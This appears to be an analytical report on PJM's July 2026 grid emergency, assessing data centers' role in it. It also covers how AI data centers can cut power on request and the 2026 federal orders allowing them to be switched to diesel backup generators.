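The heat was less severe, with the region's average temperature peaking at 93°F instead of 97°F, according to *July Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026). PJM issued 19 local equipment warnings instead of 68. From July 15, smoke from wildfires in Minnesota and Canada kept temperatures 2 to 7 degrees below the forecast. The smoke also cut solar output, so its net effect is harder to judge. Breakdowns were still above normal, with as much as 17,707 MW of generating capacity out of service.

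### What "data centers caused the emergency" would mean

The common claim that data centers caused the July emergency can mean at least three things, and the evidence leads to a different conclusion for each.

Heat and plant breakdowns account for nearly all of the change from a manageable day on July 1 to an emergency on July 2. Peak demand rose by 6.6 GW and plant outages by 3.5 GW. Even with extra cooling, data centers can account for only a very small part of that combined 10 GW increase.

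A second reading is that PJM would have avoided the emergency if there had been no data centers in its region. Testing this requires an estimate of their load. PJM's (2026) report on the accuracy of its forecasts lists the data center load that utilities recorded in four zones at the July 2025 peak. It totals 8,167 MW, of which Dominion had 5,563 MW, or 68%. The true total was somewhat higher, because several utilities supplied no records. By October 2026 Souder put the load at about 11,000 MW. PJM's planning forecast for the year beginning in June 2026 was 11,993 MW, according to the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) from Monitoring Analytics, which independently monitors PJM's markets. The equivalent forecast for the previous year, 7,927 MW, had been close to what utilities recorded. An estimate of 11 GW for July 2026 is therefore reasonable, though it may be slightly high.

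Dispatchers use judgment as well as formulas when they issue alerts, so no calculation can exactly reproduce their decisions on July 2. A rough test adds each day's peak demand to the plant capacity out of service that day, since both reduce spare capacity.

| Day | Peak demand (GW) | Plants out (GW) | Sum (GW) | Highest alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1 | 161.6 | 14.9 | 176.5 | Level 1 |
| July 2 | 168.2 | 18.4 | 186.6 | Level 2 |
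| July 3 | 159.4 | 18.1 | 177.5 | Level 2 |
| July 15 | 159.0 | 15.2–17.7 | 174.2–176.7 | Level 1 |
| July 2 without data centers | 157.2 | 18.4 | 175.6 | Probably level 1 |

Without data centers, July 2 would have looked like July 1 or July 15, when PJM declared only level 1. PJM would probably still have issued the level 1 alert, and the heat alone would have justified the hot weather alert, but the region-wide demand response calls and the level 2 alert would probably not have been needed. The margin is thin, because July 3 had a sum only 2 GW higher and did reach level 2, although PJM made that call early in the afternoon of a holiday. If data centers drew only the 8.2 GW utilities recorded a year earlier, the sum for July 2 would be 178.4 GW, above the July 3 figure. The test also leaves out wind, solar, imports and exports.

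Removing data centers would have spared the region, but so would a demand peak of 156.4 GW, which PJM expected for an ordinary summer. Demand plus outages would then have totaled 174.8 GW, slightly less than in the case without data centers. There is therefore about as much reason to blame record heat as data centers. A normal level of breakdowns would not have been enough on its own, because with 12.8 GW of plant out instead of 18.4 GW, the total would still have been 181 GW.

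These numbers contradict the third reading, that the recent growth of data centers caused the emergency. That growth was about 2.8 GW since July 2025, and subtracting it leaves a sum of 183.8 GW, far above the sum on any day when PJM stopped at level 1. Demand also rose little between two days with similar weather. June 23, 2025 and July 1, 2026 had the same average temperature, 95°F, and the same score on PJM's index of heat and humidity. Demand peaked at 160.2 GW on the first day and 161.6 GW on the second, so a year of data center growth had raised the peak by a little over 1 GW at most.

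Over a longer period, data centers matter much more. July 17, 2012, at 96°F, was about as hot as July 1, 2026, but demand peaked at 154.3 GW, 7.3 GW less than in 2026. Data centers now draw more than 7.3 GW. Some of them were already running in 2012, but the comparison suggests that the rest of the region's hot-weather demand has hardly grown. *PJM's Summer Search* (2026), by the consultancy Energy GPS, similarly describes July's loads as "not just weather".

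All of this assumes that PJM would have had the same plants and lines without data centers, which is unlikely. Capacity charges per MWh tripled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, partly because of data center load. Higher charges give owners a reason to keep old plants open, so some of those plants might have closed without data centers. That weakens the case that removing data centers would have prevented the regional shortage.

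The case against data centers is stronger for the local emergency. PJM forecast that Dominion would have 61.6% of the region's data center load in 2026, or about 6,800 MW. In May, about 710 MW of demand response had been enough for the three congested zones. Removing 6,800 MW of load from Dominion on July 2 would have relieved AP South by far more than the loss of any single generator could strain it. Without that load, and with the same lines and plants, PJM would very likely not have needed "Deploy All Resources" or the backup-generator warning. Data centers near Chicago and Columbus had little to do with the local emergency.

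Events in September support the distinction. Load peaked on September 1 at about 152,800 MW, lower than the July 2 peak would have been without any data centers. PJM still had to call on demand response that evening because it was exporting power to hotter neighboring regions and full transmission lines were keeping supply from reaching Washington, Maryland and Virginia, as it told its members in October (PJM, 2026).

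## How a data center can use less power on request

PJM's data centers drew roughly 11 GW in July 2026. If all of them had cut their draw by a quarter on the evening of July 2, PJM would have gained about 2,750 MW, not far short of the 3,250 MW it got by letting power plants exceed their permit limits. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports a cut of a quarter in a field trial in Phoenix. But the trial used 256 chips, and the 11 GW includes sites busy with live requests and sites whose owners do not control the servers.

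A data center can reduce its draw by computing less, by computing later or elsewhere, or by running partly on batteries. (It can also start its backup generators, which bring problems of their own with permits and pollution.)

### Five measures of flexibility

Five numbers describe a data center's flexibility, which is its ability to change its grid draw. Depth is the size of the cut, notice is the warning the site gets, and speed is how fast the draw falls once the cut begins. Duration is how long the site can hold the lower level, and frequency is how often the grid operator may ask. A 100 MW site might agree to cut its draw by 25 MW within 15 minutes, on two hours' notice, for up to four hours, at most 20 times a year. Those cuts would total up to 2,000 MWh a year.

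The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US nonprofit, has tried to standardize such terms. Its DCFlex program tests flexible data centers, and in March 2026 EPRI released a scheme for classifying them, according to its *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)*. *Grid flexibility classification gives structure to demand response* (Rahkonen, 2026) describes the scheme's five classes.

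| Class | Notice | Longest cut | Use per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One day | 5 hours | About 1% of hours (88) |
| B | One day | 5 hours | Up to 5% (438) |
| C | One day | More than 24 hours | Up to 10% (876) |
| D | 5 minutes | 2 hours | Up to 8% (701) |
| E | 5 minutes | More than 24 hours | More than 30% |

In June 2026 EPRI's working group was still discussing how to specify depth and speed.

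On July 2, customers in PJM's first call for demand response had to keep their power use down for eight hours, until 9:30 p.m. A class A site could have covered the tightest part of the evening, from 4:30 to 9:30 p.m., but only if PJM had called on it the day before, when the alert was still at level 1. A class D site could have responded within five minutes when generators tripped at about 5 p.m., but it commits to only two hours at such short notice.

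### Slowing, pausing and postponing work

AI data centers do most of their computing on specialized chips called accelerators, mostly Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). The quickest way to save power is to lower each chip's power limit. The chip then reduces its clock speed and voltage to stay within the limit.

The power a chip uses for computing is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. If voltage fell in step with speed, a chip running 10% slower would use 27% less of this power (1 − 0.9³). Real chips save less because some of their power use does not depend on speed. In Phoenix, Colangelo and colleagues capped the power of chips rated at about 400 W. Jobs slowed only a little at caps near 400 W and much more at lower ones. Mid-range caps slowed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, more than fine-tuning, which adapts a trained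 model to a task.

Pausing a job saves more power at once. Operators of long training runs regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which the run can resume. With some notice, the software can save a fresh checkpoint just before it stops, so the run loses only the time spent saving, paused and reloading. Without notice, the run also loses any work done since the last checkpoint. The software can also restart the job on fewer chips, which saves less power but keeps the job running.

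Large training runs are poorly suited to partial power cuts because their chips work in lockstep. If an operator caps the power of a tenth of the chips, the rest have to wait for them at every step, so it makes more sense to slow or stop the whole run.

A data center can reduce its power use by postponing work that isn't urgent. Google started with tasks such as processing YouTube videos, which it has postponed during peak periods to help grid operators in Belgium and Taiwan, according to Google's *How we’re making data centers more flexible to benefit power grids*. Users rarely notice the delay. But the site needs spare capacity to catch up later, which it won't have if its chips are busy around the clock.

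### Moving requests to another region

A data center can send chatbot requests to another data center, since users won't wait three hours for an answer. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this during a winter peak on Dominion's system. The test used two Oracle data centers, in Ashburn, Virginia, and Chicago, each with a 60 kW cluster of 80 Nvidia H100 chips running the same language model.

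The researchers lowered the power limit on every Ashburn chip to 375 W over 15 minutes and held it there for three hours. Software that routes requests by response time then sent more of them to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kW. In Ashburn, the average wait for an answer to start grew by about 30 milliseconds, which few people would notice. The wait in Chicago rose briefly, until the software there brought more chips into service.

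Williams and colleagues describe this as moving 10% of live traffic, but a benchmarking tool generated the requests. The extra 3.1 kW in Chicago was only about 5% of a cluster's rated power. The method worked, but the power reduction was well below the 25% in the Phoenix trial. It also required available chips in Chicago. A company could keep some idle, at great expense, or interrupt less urgent work there.

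Ashburn and Chicago are both in PJM's territory, so moving load from Ashburn to Chicago would have helped with July's local emergency but not with the region-wide shortage. To help with that shortage, a data center has to move work outside PJM, to a region that is not short of power.

### Batteries and cooling

A data center can use batteries to draw less power from the grid without slowing any work. Most data centers already have some, but mainly to power the servers for a few minutes while generators start. To draw 25 MW less for five hours, a site needs 125 MWh of storage. Rahkonen thinks batteries can cover cuts of up to five hours, especially at smaller sites. He notes, however, that they take up space, need time to recharge and earn little if they are rarely called on.

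Chillers run close to full capacity in a heat wave, and Rahkonen warns that turning them down to save power can make servers slow down or shut off within minutes. Cooling power can safely fall once the computers produce less heat, so at a PUE of 1.35, a site that cuts its computing load by 10 MW could reduce its total draw by as much as 13.5 MW.

### The Phoenix and London trials

Emerald AI, a startup that sells software for controlling data center power, led the Phoenix trial with Nvidia, Oracle, EPRI and a local utility. The 256 chips were in a commercial Oracle data center. The team sorted jobs into four tiers by how much speed they could lose, on average, over three to six hours. Jobs in the strictest tier, which included live serving, could not slow at all. Jobs in the other tiers could lose up to 10%, 25% or 50%.

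On May 1 and May 3, 2025, at times of peak demand for Phoenix's two utilities, the cluster cut its power by 25% over 15 minutes and held that level for three hours. On the first day the software paused some jobs and moved others onto fewer chips, and on the second it paused jobs and capped power. The team ran 33 experiments with a total of 212 jobs. Every experiment met its power target, and no job slowed by more than its tier allowed. One experiment replayed a 2020 emergency in California, cutting power by 15% and then by another 10%.

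The trial shows that software can cut power precisely when the team has measured beforehand how each job responds to lower power. It provides less evidence about a whole site, because the team measured power at the chips. If chips use 70% of a site's power and nothing else changes, a 25% cut at the chips reduces the site's total by only 17.5%. The software left live requests alone, and neither utility was short of power in early May. Most of the paper's authors also work for Emerald AI.

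A second trial, in London in December 2025, avoided some of these weaknesses. It used a cluster of 96 newer Nvidia chips that drew 130 kW, in a data center run by the cloud company Nebius. Staff at EPRI and National Grid, the British network company, sent 22 requests over five days through a web portal (Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, *Power-Flexible AI Factories*, 2026). Emerald AI did not know in advance when the requests would come or how large a cut they would require, and its software had no information about which jobs would start next. Meters on the server racks helped check the readings from the chips.

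The cluster met all of the more than 200 power targets in those requests. In a replay of a lightning strike that caused blackouts in 2019, it cut power by 30% within 40 seconds. When asked without warning to cut power by 40%, it did so in about a minute. In another test, it held a 10% cut for more than ten hours by reducing power to lower-priority jobs, while its highest-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their normal speed. PJM gives its fastest demand response customers 30 minutes to cut power, so the cluster responded much faster than July's emergency would have required.

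EPRI calls the London demonstration "small-scale" and notes that Nebius took the cluster out of production for it. The jobs were largely fine-tuning, so no customers were waiting for answers. A 100 MW site is nearly 800 times as large, and its pumps and chillers have to adjust as the chips' power changes. EPRI planned a test near that scale for late 2026 at Aurora, a Virginia site designed for nearly 100 MW. Among other DCFlex projects, Sweeney (2025) lists one with Google in North Carolina on shifting ordinary cloud work and one in Paris on whether a data center can stay connected through a grid fault.

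### Contracts and real emergencies

Google was cutting its data centers' power use on request before the Phoenix trial. In 2024 the Department of Energy could find no US data centers other than Google's that adjusted their operation to the grid, according to *Google has a plan to keep its data centers from stressing the grid* (OK Energy Today, 2025). Google reduced its machine-learning load during three grid events in Omaha in 2024. In 2025 it signed contracts for such cuts with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority. Further agreements with utilities in Arkansas, Minnesota and Michigan brought the total under contract to 1 GW by March 2026, according to *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* (Terrell, 2026).

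Google reduced demand at an Oklahoma data center at the local power authority's request during a serious emergency, Winter Storm Fern in early 2026, Wittenberg (2026) reported in *How Google turned its climate program into an AI booster*. Some data centers and cryptocurrency miners in Texas also cut back voluntarily during a January storm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Data Centers, Crypto Miners Reduced Power During Storm (1)* (2026). Neither report gives the size of the cuts, and a winter storm is an easier test than a heat wave because cooling uses little power in cold weather.

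Google does not disclose the exact terms of these contracts, including how long the cuts last and whether they are mandatory. In public filings for Indiana, the size, length and start date of the cuts are redacted, as is the payment, according to E&E News' *How data centers can learn to turn off and help the grid*. The 1 GW is therefore best read as the most Google might deliver across five utilities, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it any one utility could count on.

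OpenAI has made the largest commitment so far. Its planned data center in Effingham County, Georgia, will need about 3,200 MW, and the company has agreed to cut its use by up to 1,000 MW when demand is high, according to Georgia Power (2026). The 25-year agreement lets the utility reduce the power it delivers itself. The state's regulator approved the deal in August (Oladimeji, 2026, *OpenAI Secures Approval For 3.2GW Power Deal For Georgia Data Center*), and deliveries should begin between 2028 and 2032. Environmental groups objected that Georgia Power had redacted the contract, according to NRDC's *Transparency, Accountability Needed in Open AI Contract with Georgia Power*.

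A cut of 1,000 MW would be 31% of the site's load, a larger share than in Phoenix but within the range that the London cluster reached. In November, OpenAI said it wanted similar arrangements at future campuses, with terms that vary by site. Its head of energy policy, John McCarrick, told Geman (2026), in *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*, that a year earlier another large company was still defending "five nines". That standard requires a data center to be available 99.999% of the time, or all but about five minutes a year. "I don't think anybody's doing that now," McCarrick said.

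The companies want faster grid connections in return. Tom Wilson, a technical executive at EPRI, told Wittenberg that flexibility interests large technology companies because it can get them connected "months to years faster". In September 2026, Google, Nvidia, Emerald AI and 17 other organizations relaunched a coalition to lobby regulators for this arrangement (Harder 2026, *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers*). Emerald AI's chief executive, Varun Sivaram, told Harder that only sites whose power cuts are "verifiable and enforceable" should qualify.

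### What a megawatt-hour of computing is worth

These companies care more about connecting quickly than about being paid for the cuts, and the price of rented accelerators explains why. Suppose each accelerator accounts for 1.4 kW of a site's draw, including its share of the servers and cooling. (The London cluster drew 130 kW for 96 chips, or 1.35 kW each.) One MWh then runs 714 accelerators for an hour. At an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour each, that computing is worth about $1,800. It would be worth about $1,070 at $1.50 an hour and $2,860 at $4.

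When a data center cuts its power use, it saves only the cost of electricity and still pays for its chips and building. Even at the peak day-ahead price on July 2, a company that paused rented chips would have saved $479 and lost $1,800 for each MWh it did not use, so a busy site will rarely stop because of high power prices alone.

The $1,800 per MWh applies when a site loses work in proportion to the power it saves. More generally, the cost per MWh saved is $1,800 times the share of work lost, divided by the share of power saved. A power cap that cuts work by 10% and power by 20% therefore costs $900 per MWh. If the site can make up the work later on chips that would otherwise be idle, the cost is close to zero. The estimate is too low when a delay holds up something worth more than the rent, such as the release of a new model.

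If its chips are ready to run, a site waiting for a grid connection can make up for a year of cuts by connecting one day sooner. A 100 MW site that agrees to cut its draw by 25 MW for 88 hours a year, the limit for class A, gives up 2,200 MWh, worth about $3.9 million. A single day of full operation uses 2,400 MWh and brings in about $4.3 million in rent.

### Live users and tenants

A site with more urgent work has a harder time cutting its power by a given amount. If a share *L* of the load cannot slow, the rest has to fall by the site's total percentage cut divided by (1 − *L*). In one of the Phoenix mixes, 14 of the 32 servers ran live requests, so a 25% cut for the whole cluster meant cutting the power of the other 18 by 44%. The tiers allowed just enough slowing for this. If every training and fine-tuning job had slowed to its limit, the lost work would have equaled the output of exactly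 eight servers, or 25% of the total.

To cut a data center's power use by 25%, operators have to halve the unprotected load if half the total is protected, and stop it entirely if three quarters is protected. If more than three quarters is protected, the rest of the cut has to come from batteries, from generators or from sending requests elsewhere. Google says that services such as Search and Maps, and cloud customers in fields like healthcare, limit how flexible its sites can be.

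In a colocation data center, the owner provides space, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own servers. The owner therefore cannot cap or pause computing, and may not be able to raise the temperature either, because leases often fix it. As Rahkonen points out, the lease agreements have to cover any cut in computing, including how much warning tenants will get. The owner gets the faster grid connection while the tenants lose computing time, so the owner will probably have to share the gain through lower rent. Renegotiating could take years in an existing building with dozens of tenants on old leases, so its owner is more likely to offer batteries or generators.

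### Cuts on several days in a row

No trial has tested power reductions both as long and as deep as a heat wave can require. The trial on a London cluster lasted five days, but its longest reported reduction cut power by 10% for a little over ten hours. In July 2026, PJM called demand response on two consecutive days, for up to eight hours on the first.

The strain on a site depends mostly on its spare capacity overnight. Suppose a site normally works at 90% of capacity and cuts its work by a quarter for eight hours a day. It falls behind by 1.8 hours of full-capacity work each day (0.9 × 0.25 × 8). In the other 16 hours, it can use its spare 10% to make up 1.6 hours. After four such days, it is less than an hour behind. A site that normally works at 95% falls behind by 1.9 hours a day and can make up only 0.8, so after four days it is more than four hours behind. A site that normally works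 at 100% can't catch up without postponing or dropping other work.

Even the worst of these cases is tolerable for a single long training run. Pausing a 90-day run for eight hours on each of four days delays it by 32 hours, or 1.5%. Batteries can also get a data center through a heat wave if the grid has enough power at night to recharge them, but not through an emergency that lasts around the clock. Rahkonen judges current battery systems insufficient for cuts lasting more than 24 hours.

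### The rebound after release

When a cut ends, paused jobs resume, the site starts on its backlog, and batteries recharge. Power draw can then rise above its level before the cut, which engineers call snap-back. A site that ran at 90% of capacity before the cut and returns at 100% does 11% more computing. If all of PJM's data centers did this, they would add about 1.2 GW to the load the cut was meant to relieve.

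Batteries can cause a sharper rebound in demand when they recharge. A battery that has supplied 25 MW for four hours must take back 100 MWh, plus losses of perhaps 10%. If it recharges over four hours, a 100 MW site draws more than 127 MW during that time.

The timing of a site's return to normal power matters most in summer, when net load can keep rising after load has peaked. If sites had cut back for the first peak on July 2 and then rushed to catch up, they would have made the second peak worse. To avoid this kind of rebound, the utilities in the Phoenix trial required the cluster to ramp back up over 15 minutes and stay below its earlier power level. A rule like that works well for one site, but when thousands of megawatts are due to return at once, the grid operator also has to stagger the sites.

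### Choosing the baseline

A meter records what a site draws. To measure a cut, the utility must also estimate what the site would have drawn without it. This estimate is called the baseline. The hypothetical site described earlier draws 115 MW on a mild day and 135 MW on a hot one because of cooling. Suppose it has a 150 MW grid connection and cuts its computing by 15% on a hot evening. Its draw falls from 135 MW to about 115 MW, a cut of about 20 MW. Depending on the baseline, the utility might credit it with that amount, much more, or nothing.

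| Baseline | Level | Credited cut |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the grid connection | 150 MW | 35 MW |
| Average of recent mild days | 115 MW | 0 MW |
| Draw in the hour before the cut | 135 MW | 20 MW |

Measuring the cut from the site's connection size gives it credit for capacity it was not using. Measuring from the average of recent days leaves out the extra cooling needed in extreme heat, so a site that really cuts its power use gets no credit. Measuring from the last hour gives the right answer here, but is easy to manipulate. With two hours' notice, an operator could bring forward 10 MW of batch work, start the cut from 145 MW and claim a reduction of 30 MW instead of 20 MW.

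Using the last hour before a cut as the baseline can also give misleading results for honest operators. In London, some jobs started and finished several times an hour, so the cluster's power use rose and fell without any request from the grid. The utility can reduce both this problem and deliberate inflation of the baseline by averaging power use over the hours before it gave notice and adjusting for temperature. In Phoenix, the team measured the cut against the cluster's average base load, which is reasonable for a few hours of steady test jobs but less so for a site that adds servers every month.

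A utility can avoid much of the difficulty by setting a ceiling on the site's power draw instead of asking for a percentage cut. It could tell the site to draw no more than 115 MW between 5 and 9 p.m., then check the meter. The requests in London could take either form. A ceiling suits emergencies better because dispatchers need to know how much power the site will take. The utility still needs a realistic forecast of the site's load on a hot evening, since a ceiling above what the site would have drawn anyway gives no relief. But it makes that forecast only when it signs or updates the contract, so the operator cannot raise the ceiling by running extra jobs an hour before the cut.

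## Switching data centers to backup generators

A data center that cannot slow its computing can still meet any limit on its grid draw by switching to backup generators. Most large sites have diesel generators, installed for blackouts, that can carry their full load. In a grid emergency, running these generators can free the site's whole draw for other customers. During 2026 the US government repeatedly authorized grid operators to order data centers to make this switch. Data centers in northern Virginia have also switched without being asked, taking thousands of megawatts of demand off the grid at a time, which is itself a hazard.

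### From grid power to diesel and back

A data center's servers draw grid power through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries with electronics that smooth the voltage. If grid power fails, the batteries take over at once and the servers keep running. The diesel generators start automatically, usually reach full speed within half a minute, and then take on the load in blocks, first the servers and then the cooling.

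A planned switch is gentler than an unplanned one because the operator starts the engines and moves the load onto them before disconnecting from the grid. To return, the operator waits until grid voltage is steady, then moves the load back a block at a time while the batteries recharge.

When a 100 MW data center switches to backup generators, its grid load falls to zero while its computing continues. The Phoenix trial instead saved power by slowing or pausing jobs. Switching to generators needs no special software, and users don't have to wait longer for their jobs. But the site still uses 100 MW, so the effect on the region is much like starting a 100 MW diesel power plant nearby.

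Switching to backup generators is cheap for the owner, and air permits do more than fuel costs to keep the engines off. Large engines burn about 70 gallons of diesel per MWh, which costs $280 at an assumed price of $4 a gallon, while pausing rented chips costs roughly $1,800 per MWh. Power at PJM's main hub cost $479 per MWh for July 2, so a site that paid that price would have saved money by burning diesel.

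### The federal orders of 2026

On January 22, 2026, as Winter Storm Fern approached, Energy Secretary Chris Wright wrote to grid operators offering emergency orders covering their customers' backup generators. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026), Wright required that too few ordinary plants be available and that the generators not belong to critical facilities. The offer was a new use of section 202(c), which the department had used between 2000 and 2024 only to make power plants run or to link the Texas grid temporarily to its neighbors.

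Texas received the first order two days later. The table, from the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026), lists the periods, including extensions, when operators could order large sites onto backup generators. The last column covers a separate kind of relief that lets power plants exceed the limits in their environmental permits.

| Grid operator or utility | In force | Relief for power plants |
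|---|---|---|
| ERCOT (Texas) | January 24–27 | Separate order |
| PJM | January 26–February 2 | Separate order |
| Duke Energy (Carolinas) | January 26–February 3 | Separate order |
| PJM | May 18–20 | None |
| PJM | June 30–July 7 | Separate order |
| PJM | July 14–21 | Same order |
| Southwest Power Pool | July 20–21 | Same order |
| Southwest Power Pool | July 26–August 10 | Same order |
| PJM | September 1–8 | Same order |
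| Duke Energy Carolinas | September 3–8 | Same order |
| PJM | September 17–18 | Same order |
| Duke Energy Carolinas | September 18–21 | Same order |
| PJM | October 13–16 | Same order |

Three Florida utilities also received orders on backup units at the end of January.

The terms hardly changed between May and July. Under the Department of Energy's July 3 order, PJM could direct backup generators to run only as a last resort before a level 3 alert, or during one. The generators then had to run. PJM had to send the department a list of them within a day, and owners had to continue their usual monitoring and record-keeping as far as the emergency allowed.

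The order exempted generators that serve a critical need, such as those at hospitals, 911 call centers, military sites, water works and gas pipelines. Switching a hospital to its generators would leave it without a backup if an engine failed. The same reasoning could apply to a commercial data center that runs a city's emergency dispatch software. The order exempted "other similar facilities" but did not specify whether they include such a data center.

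The order also set no minimum size, although PJM's *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (2026) had proposed covering sites with a peak load of at least 50 MW at one connection point. Three 30 MW buildings with the same owner would meet that threshold if they shared a connection, but not if each had its own.

### Fifteen minutes to switch

PJM dated its application June 27, three days after its members approved a procedure for using such an order. The procedure starts only after PJM has called all its demand response and every available generator. PJM then issues a warning that tells utilities how many megawatts of large load may have to switch to backup generators. If conditions worsen, PJM issues an "action", and the sites have 15 minutes to switch. PJM declares level 3 at the same time, because moving sites off the grid is the last step before voltage cuts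 and load shedding.

In a region-wide shortage, PJM turns first to sites in the zones that are short of capacity. When a transmission line is at its limit, PJM chooses zones by how much their load affects that line.

It is less clear who switches the sites to backup power. In June, PJM asked the department to confirm that utilities could help, "including by disconnecting large loads". PJM (2026) left those words out when it applied again on July 13. PJM's draft manual revision, due to take effect on July 23, similarly appears to replace instructions to disconnect sites with instructions to help them switch.

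The softer wording has a practical reason. A data center that controls its own switch can start its generators before it leaves the grid, while a utility that opens the breaker remotely learns whether the generators work only after cutting the power. But a dispatcher with 15 minutes to act needs to know that demand will fall. One utility commented that it could not tell which customers the draft covered. PJM replied that "large load" means data centers until NERC defines the term.

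### Smoke without an order

PJM's July log lists no action after either of its warnings that month, and Hanson's review confirms that PJM did not use the authority. Hoplamazian (2026) reports in *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders* that both PJM and the Southwest Power Pool said in late July that they had never used it.

There is less evidence for Texas and the Carolinas, and for the September and October orders. On October 1, the Congressional Research Service still described the actual use of backup generators as unclear. Most likely, no grid operator has ordered a data center off the grid under these orders, and this is close to certain for PJM through July.

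People living near the data centers saw and smelled diesel smoke. On July 3, a bystander filmed dark smoke over a Digital Realty data center in Ashburn. The company had started its generators under PJM's demand response program, according to Business Insider's *Dark smoke rose above a Virginia data center* (2026). This is consistent with PJM's alerts, which reached level 2 that afternoon, when customers in the emergency group could run their generators. Northern Virginia Magazine reported that a Sterling resident left home on July 16 and 17 because of noise and fumes from a Vantage site, which ran its generators for almost 24 hours after a power failure. No grid operator had asked Vantage to run them.

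Data center generators can run under a federal order, under a demand response contract, because the site has lost power, or for testing. Virginia's environmental regulator cannot tell these cases apart afterward. An agency spokesperson said after the January storm that data centers do not have to notify the agency when they run generators, even in a declared emergency, according to e-mc2.gr's *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators*. A federal order would leave a better record than ordinary use, because PJM would have to list the generators.

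Some press accounts confuse the backup orders with the relief for power plants. Alexander wrote that PJM had asked data centers to switch to their own power in July, and that it relied on generators that ran 1,799 hours beyond their permits and provided 9 GW. Power plants ran those hours. Dajewski counts 1,107 of them in the first heat wave, when 94 units at 17 plants ran past their limits. The units averaged about 35 MW each, while a diesel backup engine typically produces 2 or 3 MW. The 9 GW figure seems to add the capacity used in two heat waves two weeks apart, so it probably counts some plants twice.

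The department made the mistake easier to make by putting both kinds of relief into one order on July 14. PJM's review of that week lists communicating how the order applied to power plants as one of the difficulties (PJM, 2026).

### Exhaust near homes

Most of these engines are diesels built to the federal "Tier 2" standard, which is much looser than the standard for engines that run every day. The Center for Progressive Reform's *PJM Emergency Energy Generation Order Request for Eastern U.S. Heatwave* (2026) objects that an emergency order lets them run near homes without the usual limits on hours.

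For large engines, the Tier 2 standard allows 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons combined per kWh, and 0.2 grams of fine particles. A 100 MW site running at those limits for four hours would emit about 2.6 tonnes of nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons and 80 kg of particles. If PJM had needed 1,000 MW of backup power throughout its July 2 warning, which lasted just under three hours, the totals would have been about 18 tonnes and 560 kg. If all of the roughly 6,800 MW of data centers in the Dominion zone had switched for that long, they would have emitted about 122 tonnes and 3.8 tonnes. Engines built to the stricter Tier 4 standard emit about 90% less nitrogen oxide.

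The effect on health is harder to establish. A Washington Post analysis counted 10,000 diesel generators at Virginia's data centers and linked them to at least three premature deaths a year, according to Ground News' *As data centers boom, Virginians breathe the exhaust of 10,000 diesel generators*. Blue Virginia's *VA DEQ pollution from data centers* (2026) reports state figures showing that data centers are a very small but growing source of northern Virginia's most harmful emissions. Neighborhoods beside the sites in Loudoun and Prince William counties are worse off than the regional average suggests. Permits allow far more pollution than the engines now emit, and a site could use up much of its annual allowance in a few hot days.

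PJM may order data centers to switch to backup generators only when the next step is to black out homes. Assuming each home draws 4 kW on a hot evening, shedding 1,000 MW would cut off about 250,000 homes in temperatures near 100°F. Some shops, offices and clinics that lost power would start their own diesel generators. Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, told Hoplamazian that the orders were "probably a win-win". That seems right for a few hours a year, even for most people living near the data centers, because they would also lose their air conditioning in a blackout.

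The Center for Progressive Reform argues more convincingly that the region faces that choice because PJM keeps connecting data centers faster than new supply arrives. Emergency diesel could therefore become a normal part of running the grid. As one safeguard, the orders bar generators that run under them from counting as capacity resources, so planners cannot treat them as supply. But the orders don't stop PJM from applying again for each heat wave, and it had the authority in seven separate periods between January and October.

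### Permits, fuel and numbers

State air permits normally limit when and how long backup engines may run. Since 2015, emergency orders under section 202(c) have in practice overridden these limits. The department must confine each order to the hours the emergency requires, minimize environmental harm as far as practicable, and renew any order that conflicts with environmental law at least every 90 days. Emissions under an order do not count toward a site's limits, so a site that ran for 30 hours under an order would keep its whole annual allowance.

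Virginia has also considered loosening the permits themselves. After transmission problems emerged in northern Virginia in the summer of 2022, regulators proposed letting data centers there run their generators more freely for five months. Homeowners' associations fought the plan, and the industry asked regulators to withdraw it, according to The BayNet. More recently, the state's air division issued a memo widening the definition of an emergency in which Tier 2 engines may run, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center's Polluting Generators*. That change matters more to the neighbors than the federal orders do, because it can apply on days when PJM is nowhere near level 3.

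Fuel supply limits how long a data center can run on backup generators. A 100 MW site burns about 7,000 gallons an hour, close to a tanker truck's load. An eight-hour run, as long as PJM's longest demand response call on July 2, takes 56,000 gallons. Many sites store enough for a day or more, so they could get through four eight-hour runs with some deliveries. Running around the clock for four days would take about 670,000 gallons, and other sites in the area would be ordering from the same suppliers. Sites would also be burning the reserve that protects them if a storm then brought down the lines, which is a reason to order a switch late and end it early.

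Nobody knows how much relief an order could bring. Wright estimated that US sites had more than 35 GW of backup capacity. According to Utility Dive, analysts at the research firm Capstone found only about 9 GW in federal data, including some owned by utilities and some already enrolled in demand response. PJM's spokesman said in January that PJM was still working out who had generators and how fast they could start.

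PJM calls on its demand response customers first, so an order to switch to backup generators would gain nothing from data centers that had already switched, as the Digital Realty site had on July 3. But data centers make up only about 5% of the customers in PJM's demand response programs. If they hold a similar share of the contracted megawatts, they account for about 390 MW, which leaves more than 10,000 MW of data center load that only an order could reach.

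### Whether the law reaches a customer's engine

Backup generators belong to customers, and most never feed the grid. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act covers "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission", and the Department of Energy reads "generation" to include a diesel engine behind a customer's meter. The ordinary meaning of the word includes such an engine, and Congress placed no condition on who owns the generator. The counterargument is that Congress in 1935 was writing about the power system, and an engine that supplies only its owner's building is private equipment outside that system.

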